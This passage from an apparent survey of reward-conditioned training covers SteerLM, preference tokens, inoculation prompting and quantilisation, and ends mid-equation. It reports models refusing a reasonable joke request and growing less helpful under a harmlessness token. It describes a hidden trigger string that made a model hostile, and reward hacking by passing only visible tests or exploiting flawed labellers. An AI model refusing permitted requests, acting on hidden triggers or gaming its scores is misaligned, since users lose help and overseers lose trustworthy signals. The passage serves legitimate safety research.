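Some methods put several scores in the input, so their results show how well a model separates them. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA trained models with 13 billion and 43 billion parameters using seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. The labels were ordinary text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Volunteers had rated 48,800 conversations from the Open Assistant project on these attributes, and the researchers converted each rating to a whole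 number from 0 to 9. They trained a second model to predict the ratings, used it to label another 348,600 conversations, and trained the main model on all the conversations. They then had the main model write new answers with quality set to 9, relabelled these answers, and trained it on them too.

The labels improved the model's answers. The researchers had GPT-4 score each model's answers to 80 questions. A model trained on the Open Assistant conversations reached 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's total score without labels and 96.2% with them. Replacing the human ratings with predicted ones added 4.6 points, probably because a single predictor is more consistent than many volunteers. The complete method reached 104.2%.

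It is less clear what "quality:9" had come to mean. With quality and helpfulness set to 9, the 43-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the gain came from better answers rather than longer ones. Twelve human raters also preferred SteerLM's answers, but by a smaller margin, and the 95% intervals for the two models' ratings overlapped.

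The toxicity and humour settings worked, but not quite as their names suggest. On 100 hostile prompts, a toxicity classifier gave the model's answers these average scores:

| Requested toxicity | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Each step up in the toxicity setting made the answers more toxic, but answers at the highest setting were close in toxicity to those at the lowest. The training data may have contained few very toxic answers, or the volunteers may have used the word differently from the classifier. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any, so a low humour setting had come to include refusing a reasonable request. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a long list of activities at low settings and only "By spending it with you, of course!" at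 9. In this second example, raising the humour setting also removed the useful part of the answer, though two prompts are not a systematic test.

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured such side effects more thoroughly in *Controllable Preference Optimization*. They trained Mistral-7B with tokens for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each with levels up to 5. The first stage was ordinary training on labelled answers. In the second, the model learned from pairs of answers ranked by how closely they matched the requested levels and, for any attribute without a requested level, by how high they scored. GPT-4 then rated the model's answers from 1 to 10 on a separate test for each attribute.

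| Request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| None (trained with DPO) | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| The best request for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

Each score token raised the attribute it named, but asking for harmlessness also reduced helpfulness from 7.11 to 4.09. The harmlessness ratings came from different datasets than the helpfulness and honesty ratings, and one of the harmlessness datasets consisted of harmful requests. The model therefore probably saw the harmlessness token mostly with requests it should refuse, and learned to associate the token with being unhelpful.

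Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 for their method, but this figure uses a different token for each test. The best single token, honesty 5, averaged 6.71, the same as an improved version of DPO they trained on the same data. Someone using the model for mixed requests would need to know in advance which token suits each one, or ask for all three goals at once. The results don't include that combination.

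### Requests for rare combinations

Getting a model to score high on every measure at once is difficult because few training answers do. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B on conversations labelled with two scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Most answers scored near the middle on both, and very few scored high on both.

The researchers first trained the model on the original data. They then had it write 20,000 new answers, asking for the highest value of one score and a random value of the other. They rescored these answers, discarded any below the 70th percentile on both scores, and trained on the rest together with the best of the original data. The model already offered a considerable range of good trade-offs after the first stage, so it could partly combine scores it had rarely seen together. Training on the new answers improved the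 range further.

The method therefore needed little compute. With two extra rounds it took 153 GPU hours, while training five separate models with reinforcement learning, one for each weighting of the two scores, took 1,477 GPU hours and gave worse trade-offs. Yang and colleagues also tried three scores at once, for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and found that their method gave more balanced results than reinforcement learning.

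They also had to deal with a mismatch between what users want to express and what a score expresses. A user may think that helpfulness matters more than harmlessness, in a ratio of 70 to 30. But a score in the input is a level to reach, and it doesn't specify how important that level is. The obvious translation is to ask for 70% of the range in helpfulness and 30% in harmlessness. This worked worse than asking for more of both. With N scores and weights wᵢ that add up to one, the rule they adopted is

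$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N \\[2pt] r_i^{\min} + N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i < 1/N \end{cases}$$

Here Rᵢ is the score to request, and scores in the training data range from rᵢᵐⁱⁿ to rᵢᵐᵃˣ. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the rule sets the requested score at the maximum for helpfulness and 60% of the way up the range for harmlessness. Translating the weights literally into scores would set the harmlessness score lower than necessary, and a model that has learned its scores well will produce less harmless responses as a result.

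Later methods aim to let users specify the trade-off between objectives. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, trained a single model on several objectives at once, so that users can change the balance without retraining. The model gave better trade-offs than existing methods on two summarisation datasets. *One Model for All* (2026) also trains a model once to follow different trade-offs. It defines alignment as optimising a model for one fixed preference, and controllability as the model's behaviour varying systematically with the user's preferences. By these definitions, Guo's DPO model is aligned but not controllable.

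### Are numbers more than names?

If each level of a score has its own new token, nothing tells the model that level 4 lies between levels 3 and 5. It has to learn what each token means from that token's own examples. A continuous input has the order built in. In *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, for example, the score s enters the model as a vector v(s), and training sets the vectors a and b:

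$$v(s) = s\,a + b$$

A score of 0.5 therefore lies halfway between 0 and 1, although the network's output may not change evenly with the score. A number written as text is an intermediate case. The model has already learned from the many ratings in its training text that 9 is more than 6, but it still has to learn that this ordering applies to the labels in its input.

It is unclear whether models learn how score levels relate to each other. SteerLM's toxicity rose with each requested level, and Yang and colleagues found that the scores their model earned rose with the scores they requested. But a model that had learned each level separately would show the same pattern, as long as every level occurred in training. Neither experiment ran the better test of leaving one level, say 5, out of training and checking whether the model could infer it from 4 and 6.

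One earlier result suggests that small models make little use of the numerical order of scores. Prabhumoye and colleagues got much less benefit from toxicity scores with two decimal places than from two fixed values. If their model had treated 0.12 and 0.13 as similar, the examples for one score would have helped it learn the other, and the extra precision would have hurt less. Yang's scores had one decimal place and worked well, but his model was far larger and had more examples of each score.

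With numbers, the model also has to learn what the scale measures and which end is better. That may be one reason phrases worked better than numbers in the dialogue experiment by Abadal Lloret and colleagues. The phrase-trained model's text also stayed close to what the original model would write, while the number-trained model's text strayed very far from it. The number-trained model used a simplified version of SteerLM, so the full method might do better.

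### Meaningful phrases and arbitrary ones

If words help because the model already understands them, an arbitrary phrase in the same place should help less. The best tests of this come from work on inoculation prompting, a technique for when developers have to train on data that sometimes teach a bad habit along with a useful skill. They add an instruction that asks for the bad habit to every training example, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. The model then shows much less of the habit.

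Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters. Their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, is separate from Wichers's paper with the same main title. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were the same in both cases, so only the instruction's wording could determine which habit the model kept.

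To find out how much the meaning matters, they trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes a model hostile in unrelated conversations, and compared four instructions:

| Instruction during training | Did it prevent the hostility? |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The assistant's code often has a subtle error | Yes |
| The assistant writes code, in similar wording but with no mention of errors | No |
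| An arbitrary string of characters | No |

Wichers and colleagues, whose paper appeared the same month, found the same pattern in other settings. In an experiment with restaurant reviews, an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience restored most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. When they trained a model on programs that cheated by passing only the visible test, an instruction asking for such programs reduced cheating far more than unrelated instructions did.

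Tan and colleagues propose an explanation based on how surprising the training examples are. Training changes a model more when the model gave the example a low probability. If the instruction already makes Spanish probable, training on a Spanish answer does little to change the model's general behaviour. An arbitrary string leaves the answer as surprising as before, so training makes Spanish more probable everywhere. In support of this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions tended to work better the more strongly they brought out the bad behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions brought out cheating beforehand, because the model had not learned to follow instructions, yet some of them still worked.

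Arbitrary reward tokens can still be useful despite these results. In inoculation prompting, every example of the bad habit has the phrase in front of it, and often no other examples show how to behave without it, so the model must already understand the phrase. Conditional training includes both good and bad text, and the model learns what each token means from the contrast. In another of Tan's experiments, the researchers put an arbitrary string in the prompts of 6,000 examples of insecure code and left it out of 6,000 examples of secure code. From this contrast, the model learned to be hostile when the string was present and to behave normally when it was absent.

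The same experiment shows how a sentence can combine familiar ideas. The researchers could stop the string from having this effect by adding a training instruction stating that the model behaved unusually when the prompt contained "an unusual token". They didn't have to identify the string or say which examples contained it. Instructions that mentioned no such trigger were much less effective.

### Teaching an arbitrary name

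Developers can also give an arbitrary name a meaning before using it. Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals when its instructions said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when they said "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was clearly weaker than a direct instruction to write in capitals. The model had learned both names in the same training run, and the researchers don't know why only one worked properly.

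O'Brien and colleagues did this on a much larger scale with their documents about a special setting in which an AI may misbehave. To check whether the documents' content mattered, they wrote other sets about harmless settings, such as one in which the AI relates every question to baking. The documents about misbehaviour reduced harmful advice, the behaviour in the training examples, by 31.5 percentage points on average, and the harmless ones reduced it by 9.3. For other kinds of misbehaviour, the reductions were 20.3 and 13.3 points. The content therefore mattered a great deal for harmful advice, but for other misbehaviour the harmless documents gave most of the benefit. In reinforcement learning, the harmless documents gave no reliable protection.

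The model also learned a less precise meaning for the token than the documents gave. When the researchers replaced the token with ordinary words in the instruction "You are an AI assistant in X mode", harmful advice rose from 21% with no such mode to 51% for "quarantine", 43% for "simulation" and 38% for "sandbox". None of these words had any effect before the training on harmful advice. The models trained with reinforcement learning reacted more to the token than to the sentence around it, and often still misbehaved when the instruction said the AI was not in the special setting.

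Training on more documents didn't make the meaning more precise either. In a new series of runs, harmful advice was least common, at 26%, with about 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn poorly from conditional statements, so beyond a certain point the many examples of misbehaving AIs influence the model more than the explanation that they misbehave only in one setting. This casts doubt on Nordby's expectation that harder training gives a model a more precise understanding of each token, although he had in mind labelled examples, which show directly what happens with and without a token.

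Familiar words are not precise either. In Tan's experiments, instructions that mentioned malice prevented hostility almost completely, while those that mentioned only being evil worked less well. Wichers and colleagues told a small model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct, to stop it from learning to agree with everything. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. A word also has to refer to something already in the model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) includes three traits that the researchers expected to be hard to elicit with a prompt, and instructions asking for them had little effect. For such traits, a familiar word has little advantage over a new token, and the model has to learn the trait from examples.

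### Finding out what a token means to the model

The experiments described so far examine the text a model produces when a reward token is in its input, but not what happens inside the network. Research on other tokens and phrases suggests how developers could investigate this.

One way to find out what a score token means to a model is to ask the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught models new words for concepts such as flattery, wrong answers and text length by adjusting only the numbers that represent each word. They then asked the model to define the words. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a definition, they replaced the new word with it in the input and measured whether it had the same effect.

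Some descriptions passed this test even though they made no sense to people, so an accurate description can still tell developers little. Hewitt and colleagues call such descriptions "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to the concept but cause similar behaviour in the model.

Another way is to compare the network's internal activity under different inputs. After inoculation prompting, some prompts bring the bad habit back, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that even some harmless instructions do this in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the network's state just before it answered under each prompt with its state under the original training instruction. The more similar the two states were, the more strongly the prompt brought the habit back, and this similarity predicted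 the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is a correlation for two habits in two sizes of one model family, so it doesn't prove that the internal state causes the behaviour.

Both methods would be easy to try on a reward token. Developers could ask a model what its "good" token means, replace the token with the answer, and compare the results. If "long and confident" had the same effect as "good", they would have found another goal that fits their labels. They could then collect long, confident answers that are wrong and have a more careful labeller mark them as bad.

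## Whether asking for a high score produces one

A model that has learned exactly what its scores measure can still do worse when asked for the highest score. Conditional training teaches it which responses tended to come before high scores, and some of those responses scored high by luck.

Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question. It can guess, which scores 1 one time in five and 0 otherwise, or admit that it doesn't know, which always scores 0.6. Half of its past responses to such questions were guesses. Only guesses ever scored 1, so by the conditioning rule a model asked for a score of 1 always guesses:

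$$p(\text{guess} \mid 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

When asked for a score of 1, the model averages 0.2, half of the 0.4 it would average with no score in its input. Asking for 0.6 would have led it to admit ignorance and score 0.6, and a model trained to maximise its average score would also learn to admit ignorance. Conditioning on a score of 1 correctly describes what a response with that score probably looked like, but developers want the response with the highest average score, which may be different. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, when outcomes are partly random, a high target favours actions that sometimes turn out very well over actions that do well on average.

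### Luck in the data

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed the same failure in trained agents. In the paper's gambling game, one action always earns 1. One of the two bets also earns 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. Under random play, this bet accounts for a third of the attempts that earned 1, so a perfect learner asked for 1 would take the bet a third of the time and average −0.17.

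The researchers tested Decision Transformer on this game and two harder ones, Connect Four and the sliding puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent neglected the rightmost column one time in five, and some of the training data came from a player who always used that column. In 2048, new tiles appear at random. The table gives each method's best average result, out of a maximum of 1. CQL is a standard reinforcement learning method for recorded data, and ESPER is the researchers' remedy.

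| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

According to the paper's running text, Decision Transformer scored no more than 0.2 on Connect Four. On 2048, it did no better with five million frames of data than with 250,000.

Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, an agent can reliably achieve a requested outcome if and only if the outcome is independent of chance events. More precisely, knowing that an attempt reached the outcome must not help anyone predict how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A payout of 1 fails this test, because anyone who knows the payout was 1 also knows that the bet won.

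ESPER sorts attempts into groups and replaces each attempt's return with its group's average. A network does the sorting, and training penalises it whenever the group helps another network predict the environment's next response. The agent then trains on the averages. In the guessing example, all guesses would get the label 0.2 and all admissions of ignorance the label 0.6. The highest available request would be 0.6, which would lead the model to admit ignorance. The method depends on a good model of how the environment behaves, and its training is sensitive to the choice of settings.

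Another reply is to condition on advantage, as Amin and colleagues did with their robots. This works fully only if the advantage excludes luck. In the guessing example, past responses averaged 0.4, so a lucky guess beat the average by 0.6 and an admission beat it by 0.2. A "better than average" token would apply to both.

| What the label measures | Request | Share of guesses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
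| No label | None | 50% | 0.40 |
| Score received | 1 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Score received | 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 |
| Whether the score received was above average | Yes | 17% | 0.53 |
| Average score for that kind of response | 0.6 (the highest) | 0% | 0.60 |

The robots' advantage counted actual rewards for only 50 steps, so it included luck during those steps but not after them.

For language models, a reward model already does some of this averaging, because it smooths out disagreements between raters. But a reward model that can identify the right answer still gives a lucky guess a high score. To avoid this, the scores also have to be averaged over whatever the language model couldn't predict when it answered, for example by scoring many guesses at similar questions and giving each one the mean score.

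### When a request gets what it asks for

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out conditions under which an agent gets the return it is asked for. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their theorem for a perfect learner with unlimited data has three assumptions:

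- The data cover the request. From every starting point, at least a share α of the attempts earned exactly the requested return.
- Outcomes are nearly deterministic. At each step, the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε.
- The target stays consistent, which means that it falls by the amount of each reward received, as in Decision Transformer.

The shortfall is then limited:

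$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

With no randomness, ε is zero and the agent gets exactly the return it is asked for. If it is asked for the best possible return and some attempts in the data achieved it, the agent behaves optimally. In the guessing example, ε is 0.2, α is 0.1 and H is 1, so the theorem limits the shortfall to 2.4, which guarantees nothing because scores only go up to 1.

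A small amount of randomness in the rewards can make an agent do badly when asked for a high score. In one of the paper's examples, with ε set to 0.01, one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while the other has a 1% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gives nothing. An agent asked for 1 always picks the second action and averages 0.01. Asking for 0.99 would make it pick the first, but in another example no requested score makes the agent reliably choose the better action. That action has a 99% chance of giving 1 but makes up only 1% of the data, while the worse action has a 1% chance of giving 1 and makes up the other 99%. Both actions therefore produced equally many successes, so an agent asked for 1 chooses each half the time and averages 0.5.

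Brandfonbrener and colleagues also showed that the data required can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even without randomness. One of their examples needs on the order of 10^(H/2) attempts for a task of H steps, which is ten billion for 20 steps. Reinforcement learning methods based on dynamic programming avoid this because they calculate the value of each step from the value of the next, so they need examples of the individual steps but not of a whole successful attempt.

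Dynamic programming methods can be unstable in practice, and return-conditioned learning sometimes beats them. It did well on a simulated robot hand with only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not optimal. But dynamic programming did much better on mazes that required combining parts of different attempts.

### Evidence about things the model can't see

A high score is also evidence about the circumstances of the attempt, which may be hidden from the model. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert sees only which box the expert opened and what was inside. When the model acts for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because every box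 the expert opened contained one.

The model has treated its own choice as evidence, although only the expert's choice depended on where the prize was. If Θ is the prize's position and a is the box chosen, ordinary conditioning gives

$$P(\Theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad P(\Theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The notation do(a) means that something outside the recorded process set the action, so the action is not evidence about Θ. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating all of a model's own actions this way and treating only its observations as evidence.

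They apply the same argument to requests for a return. A model given a high score in its input acts as if the hidden circumstances were those in which high scores occurred. Suppose experienced engineers often install a fix without testing it because they know it is safe, and their work gets high scores. An agent asked for a high score may skip the tests too, without knowing whether the fix is safe.

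Training on the model's own attempts removes the expert's hidden knowledge from the data, but the score in the input can still mislead later steps. Suppose a model is asked to get the prize and opens box 1. The request and the choice together imply that the prize is in box 1, and if the model plans its next step on that basis, it may not look inside. The problem shrinks when the input contains enough information to reveal the relevant circumstances, because the model then doesn't need to infer them from the request.

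### Single answers and agents with tools

Most of these conditions hold when a model writes a single answer. Nothing outside the model intervenes while it writes, and a classifier or program always gives the same text the same score. The score comes at the end, so there is no running target to keep consistent. Disagreement among human raters adds some randomness, but the main exception is a question the model can't reliably answer. The correct answer is fixed, but if the model can't distinguish its right guesses from its wrong ones, its score depends on luck. Score conditioning should therefore work better for toxicity or code style than for factual accuracy, because whether a text is toxic depends largely on its words, which are available to the model.

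Whether the training data covers a requested score depends on the task. If none of the model's past answers to hard problems earned the top score, a request for that score on a hard problem has no matching examples in the data.

Fewer of the conditions hold for agents that use tools. Websites change, people reply unpredictably, and the agent sees only part of the systems it works on. Successful attempts also become rarer as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right with probability 0.9 completes about 0.5% of its attempts without a mistake. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks for return-conditioned agents, such as Atari games and simulated walking robots, are deterministic or nearly so. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that such agents would do well in less predictable settings.

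### Joining the good parts of different attempts

Even in a predictable environment, an agent may fail to combine what went well in one attempt with what went well in another. Suppose it has to book a flight and then a hotel, and neither choice affects the other. The data contain two attempts:

| Attempt | Points for flight | Points for hotel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Second | 1 | 5 | 6 |

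Together, the better flight and the better hotel would earn 11 points. An agent asked for 7 points books the better flight, subtracts its 6 points from the target, and then books the worse hotel because the remaining target is 1 point. Dynamic programming would value the hotels separately and find the better combination.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Some recorded attempts began at the start and moved upwards, and others began on the left and reached the goal. Decision Transformer failed completely. It uses the whole history of an attempt, and no recorded attempt from the start had turned towards the goal.

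RvS, a simpler method that uses only the current state and the requested return, did almost as well as dynamic programming. But it did so by following the usual behaviour, which happened to take it to a place from which the data included a path to the goal. When the researchers added attempts that went to the right, RvS failed too. Language models are more like Decision Transformer than RvS because they condition on everything in the input, including their earlier mistakes.

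In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) solve the problem by setting the agent's target at every step to the highest return that any recorded attempt obtained from that point onwards. In the booking example, the target after the flight becomes 5 instead of 1, so the agent books the better hotel and earns 11. An extended version that looks several steps ahead provably finds the best behaviour the data support, which previously required dynamic programming.

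With the same kind of target, Decision Transformer found shortest paths after training on random walks. But the highest return in the data is a poor target when it came from luck. In the guessing example, the highest return is 1, so an agent given that target would guess.

Liu and colleagues describe two other remedies with similar aims. One replaces the recorded returns with estimates from a separate reinforcement learning method, and the other shortens the agent's history to exclude a poor start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes difficulty joining parts of different attempts as a limitation of the basic approach. The experiments used agents in simulated control tasks, so they don't establish how well a large language model would combine parts of written attempts.

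### Scores above any in the training data

Developers often want to ask for a higher score than the best in their data. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) calls it general practice to start Decision Transformer with a target above the theoretical maximum. Chen and colleagues reported that their model was "sometimes capable of extrapolation", giving the Atari game Seaquest as an example.

Most of Decision Transformer's advantage seems to come from selecting good behaviour already in the data. Chen and colleagues trained it on recordings of three simulated robots and scored it on a scale where 100 is expert performance. When the data came from an agent's whole training history, good and bad, Decision Transformer averaged 62.0, compared with 22.9 for plain imitation. When the data came from a single agent of medium skill, there was little to select from, and both methods averaged 61.4.

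In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested RvS with increasingly high target returns. The return it achieved followed the target until the target came near the highest return in the data. Beyond that point, performance dropped sharply when the data was mostly poor attempts by a simulated walking robot, but held steady when the data was better.

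Decision Transformer's performance held steady on all of these datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the model was ignoring targets outside its training range. They tested this by merging the target and the robot's state into a single token, so that the network couldn't ignore the target without also ignoring the state. Performance then followed the target closely and fell quickly when the target was too high. This suggests that Decision Transformer's performance holds steady under impossible targets largely because the model ignores them.

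One remedy is to deliberately train the agent to tolerate requests for excessively high returns. Training gives more weight to the best attempts and raises the labels of some of them above the highest return in the data, while keeping their actions the same. The agent thus learns to respond to an excessive request with the best behaviour it knows. This improved RvS by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8% on average, without tuning the target.

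Language models can extrapolate when the requested property is simple. *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control* (2021) reports nearly perfect control of sentence length beyond the training limit of 20 when the desired length was fed to a small network as a continuous number. Length is easy to extend because a longer sentence just needs more words, but a model has no comparable rule for writing a better answer than any it has seen.

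Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on fixed collections of scored responses, with goals written in words, such as "a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80". After training, they requested scores 1.04 to 1.24 times the highest threshold used in training. As the requested score rose, results for both toxicity and code improved slightly and then declined. The largest multiplier raises a code threshold of 0.82 to 1.02, which is above the maximum possible score of 1.

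The forum post *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* had proposed using a continuous input to ask for such scores. In Li and colleagues' tests, continuous inputs did worse than binned tokens even within the training range. With continuous scores, 61.4% of programs worked, compared with 71.8% with bins.

Li and colleagues also tried to get higher-scoring responses from ordinary requests. A top-bin token specifies a typical response from the top bin, so they trained on goals of the form "at least this score" instead. A high-scoring response served as an example for several thresholds. The table compares the variants with imitation of the best quarter of the data and with two methods that keep generating new responses. Toxicity is the average for the most toxic of five continuations, and efficiency ranges from 0 to 1.

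| Method | Toxicity | Working programs | Code efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best quarter | 0.139 | 72.3% | 0.563 |
| Binned tokens | 0.134 | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Thresholds as tokens | 0.125 | 76.4% | 0.676 |
| Thresholds in words | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 |
| *Quark* | 0.107 | 81.3% | 0.730 |
| PPO | 0.102 | 82.6% | 0.719 |

For a perfect learner, "at least the top threshold" and "in the top bin" would mean the same thing because they cover the same responses, so any gain from thresholds must come from how the network generalises across goals. Li and colleagues also dropped all goals below the median. Without that step, thresholds as tokens did worse than binned tokens on both tasks, with a toxicity of 0.173, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out the weaker half of the data.

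*Quark* and PPO did better because they could learn from responses that weren't in the original collection, though they took about 1.4 to 2 times as long to train as the method that states thresholds in words. Even a little new data can help. In *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (Chan, 2021), a system for improving texts and proteins did better when given a few examples with scores beyond its main training range.

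However, new data are useful only if they are scored accurately. *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement* (2023) warns that a scorer trained on ordinary examples can be inaccurate for texts outside their range, which is where developers would rely on it.

Gathering new data also doesn't remove the effect of luck. If we repeatedly train the model in the guessing example on new responses and always condition it on a score of 1, it keeps guessing, because only guesses score 1. With the "better than average" token, by contrast, a second round of training on the first round's responses would reduce guesses from 17% to 4% and raise the average score to 0.58.

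## Whether conditioning exploits a flawed score less than maximising does

Some answers get high scores only because the labeller made a mistake. A program may pass its tests by recognising them, or a wrong answer may convince a tired rater. If such an exploit earns the highest score, a model that maximises its score will write only that exploit, even if it was originally rare. A model conditioned on a high score should write exploits only as often as they occurred among the high-scoring answers in its training data.

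Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, uses this difference to argue for conditioning. RLHF pushes a model towards the highest possible score, even if getting it means exploiting the raters' biases. With score conditioning, developers can ask for a high score that people still reach regularly. Steiner compares this to quantilisation, an older idea for limiting how hard an AI system optimises.

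### Sampling from the better part of normal behaviour

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation as a safer alternative to maximising. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the method. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of actions, such as how often people would take each action in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top n%. A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10%.

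Taylor proved that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantiliser is at most 10 times that of relying on the original distribution, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantiliser. This is because a 0.1-quantiliser chooses only from the best tenth of the original distribution, measured by probability, which makes each action at most ten times as likely as before.

The same reasoning applies to a reward token. For any given prompt,

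$$P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{P(\text{exploit and high})}{P(\text{high})} \le \frac{P(\text{exploit})}{P(\text{high})}$$

Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits the labeller. When the model gets the "high" token, at most one answer in 100 will be an exploit if "high" means the top tenth, and at most one in ten if it means the top hundredth. If it means the top thousandth, every answer could be an exploit, and the model may behave just like a maximiser.

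This holds even if the labeller is inconsistent. The token multiplies an answer's probability by p(high | x, y) / p(high | x), and the numerator can't exceed 1. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, people liked 43% of what the base model wrote, so asking for "good" could make an answer at most 2.3 times as likely.

However, the bound applies to each prompt separately, while developers usually set one threshold for all prompts. On a very hard problem, perhaps one answer in 10,000 earns the top token honestly, while one in 1,000 earns it through an exploit. A model conditioned on the top token would then write an exploit about 91% of the time, even if a tenth of all answers in the training data had that token. Setting a threshold for each prompt would restore the bound, but the top tenth of answers to this problem would be mostly honest failures.

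### How much to ask for

A flawed score can make a more ambitious request worse than a modest one. Suppose the score overstates an answer's true value by k on average over the base distribution, and never understates it. Since asking for the top fraction q multiplies the average error by at most 1/q,

$$\text{average true value} \;\ge\; \text{average score in the top } q \;-\; \frac{k}{q}$$

The table uses invented scores between 0 and 1, with an average error of 0.01.

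| Request | Average score | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Top tenth | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Top fiftieth | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Top hundredth | 0.98 | None |

These are worst cases, in which all of the labeller's errors fall on the top answers. If the errors are spread evenly, asking for higher scores still helps. A developer who doesn't know where the errors are has a reason to stop at about the top tenth of answers.

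No other method gives a higher average score than quantilisation for the same limit on risk. The forum post *when to use quantilization* goes through Taylor's proof. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, the average score is highest when the top-scoring actions get that full increase and the rest are dropped, as in quantilisation.

The guarantee only limits expected harm to a multiple of the base distribution's, so it offers little protection if that distribution contains rare disasters. MIRI mentions that quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in likelihood multiply across decisions. If an agent makes 20 decisions and picks each from the top tenth, a particular sequence of decisions can become 10²⁰ times as likely as before. An agent is therefore safer with one score for a whole task than with a "good" token before every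 step.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, questions the whole approach. It argues that a quantiliser gains power only by choosing actions that are rarer in the trusted distribution, and that rarer actions are also less certain to be safe. A simple quantiliser has to write about ten answers to find one in the top tenth, and that computing power might be more useful in a larger model. One reader answered that quantilisers are meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the model they sample from. Another pointed out that conditioning makes a quantiliser easy to build if the training data already include rewards, since developers can ask for a reward in the top 5%.

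Steiner also has reservations about conditioning. Learning what answers look like at every score is much harder than learning to get a high one, so he expects conditioned models to perform worse. Conditioning still exploits the raters somewhat, and does so more as the requested score rises. He thinks the problem is whatever behaviour gets the very highest scores, and that it matters little which method finds it.

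### The same target by another route

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can have exactly the same target as conditioning. Take any distribution π over answers to a prompt x, and let the reward be log p(high | x, y), the logarithm of the chance that the labeller rates y high. With a penalty of weight 1, the objective is

$$\begin{aligned}
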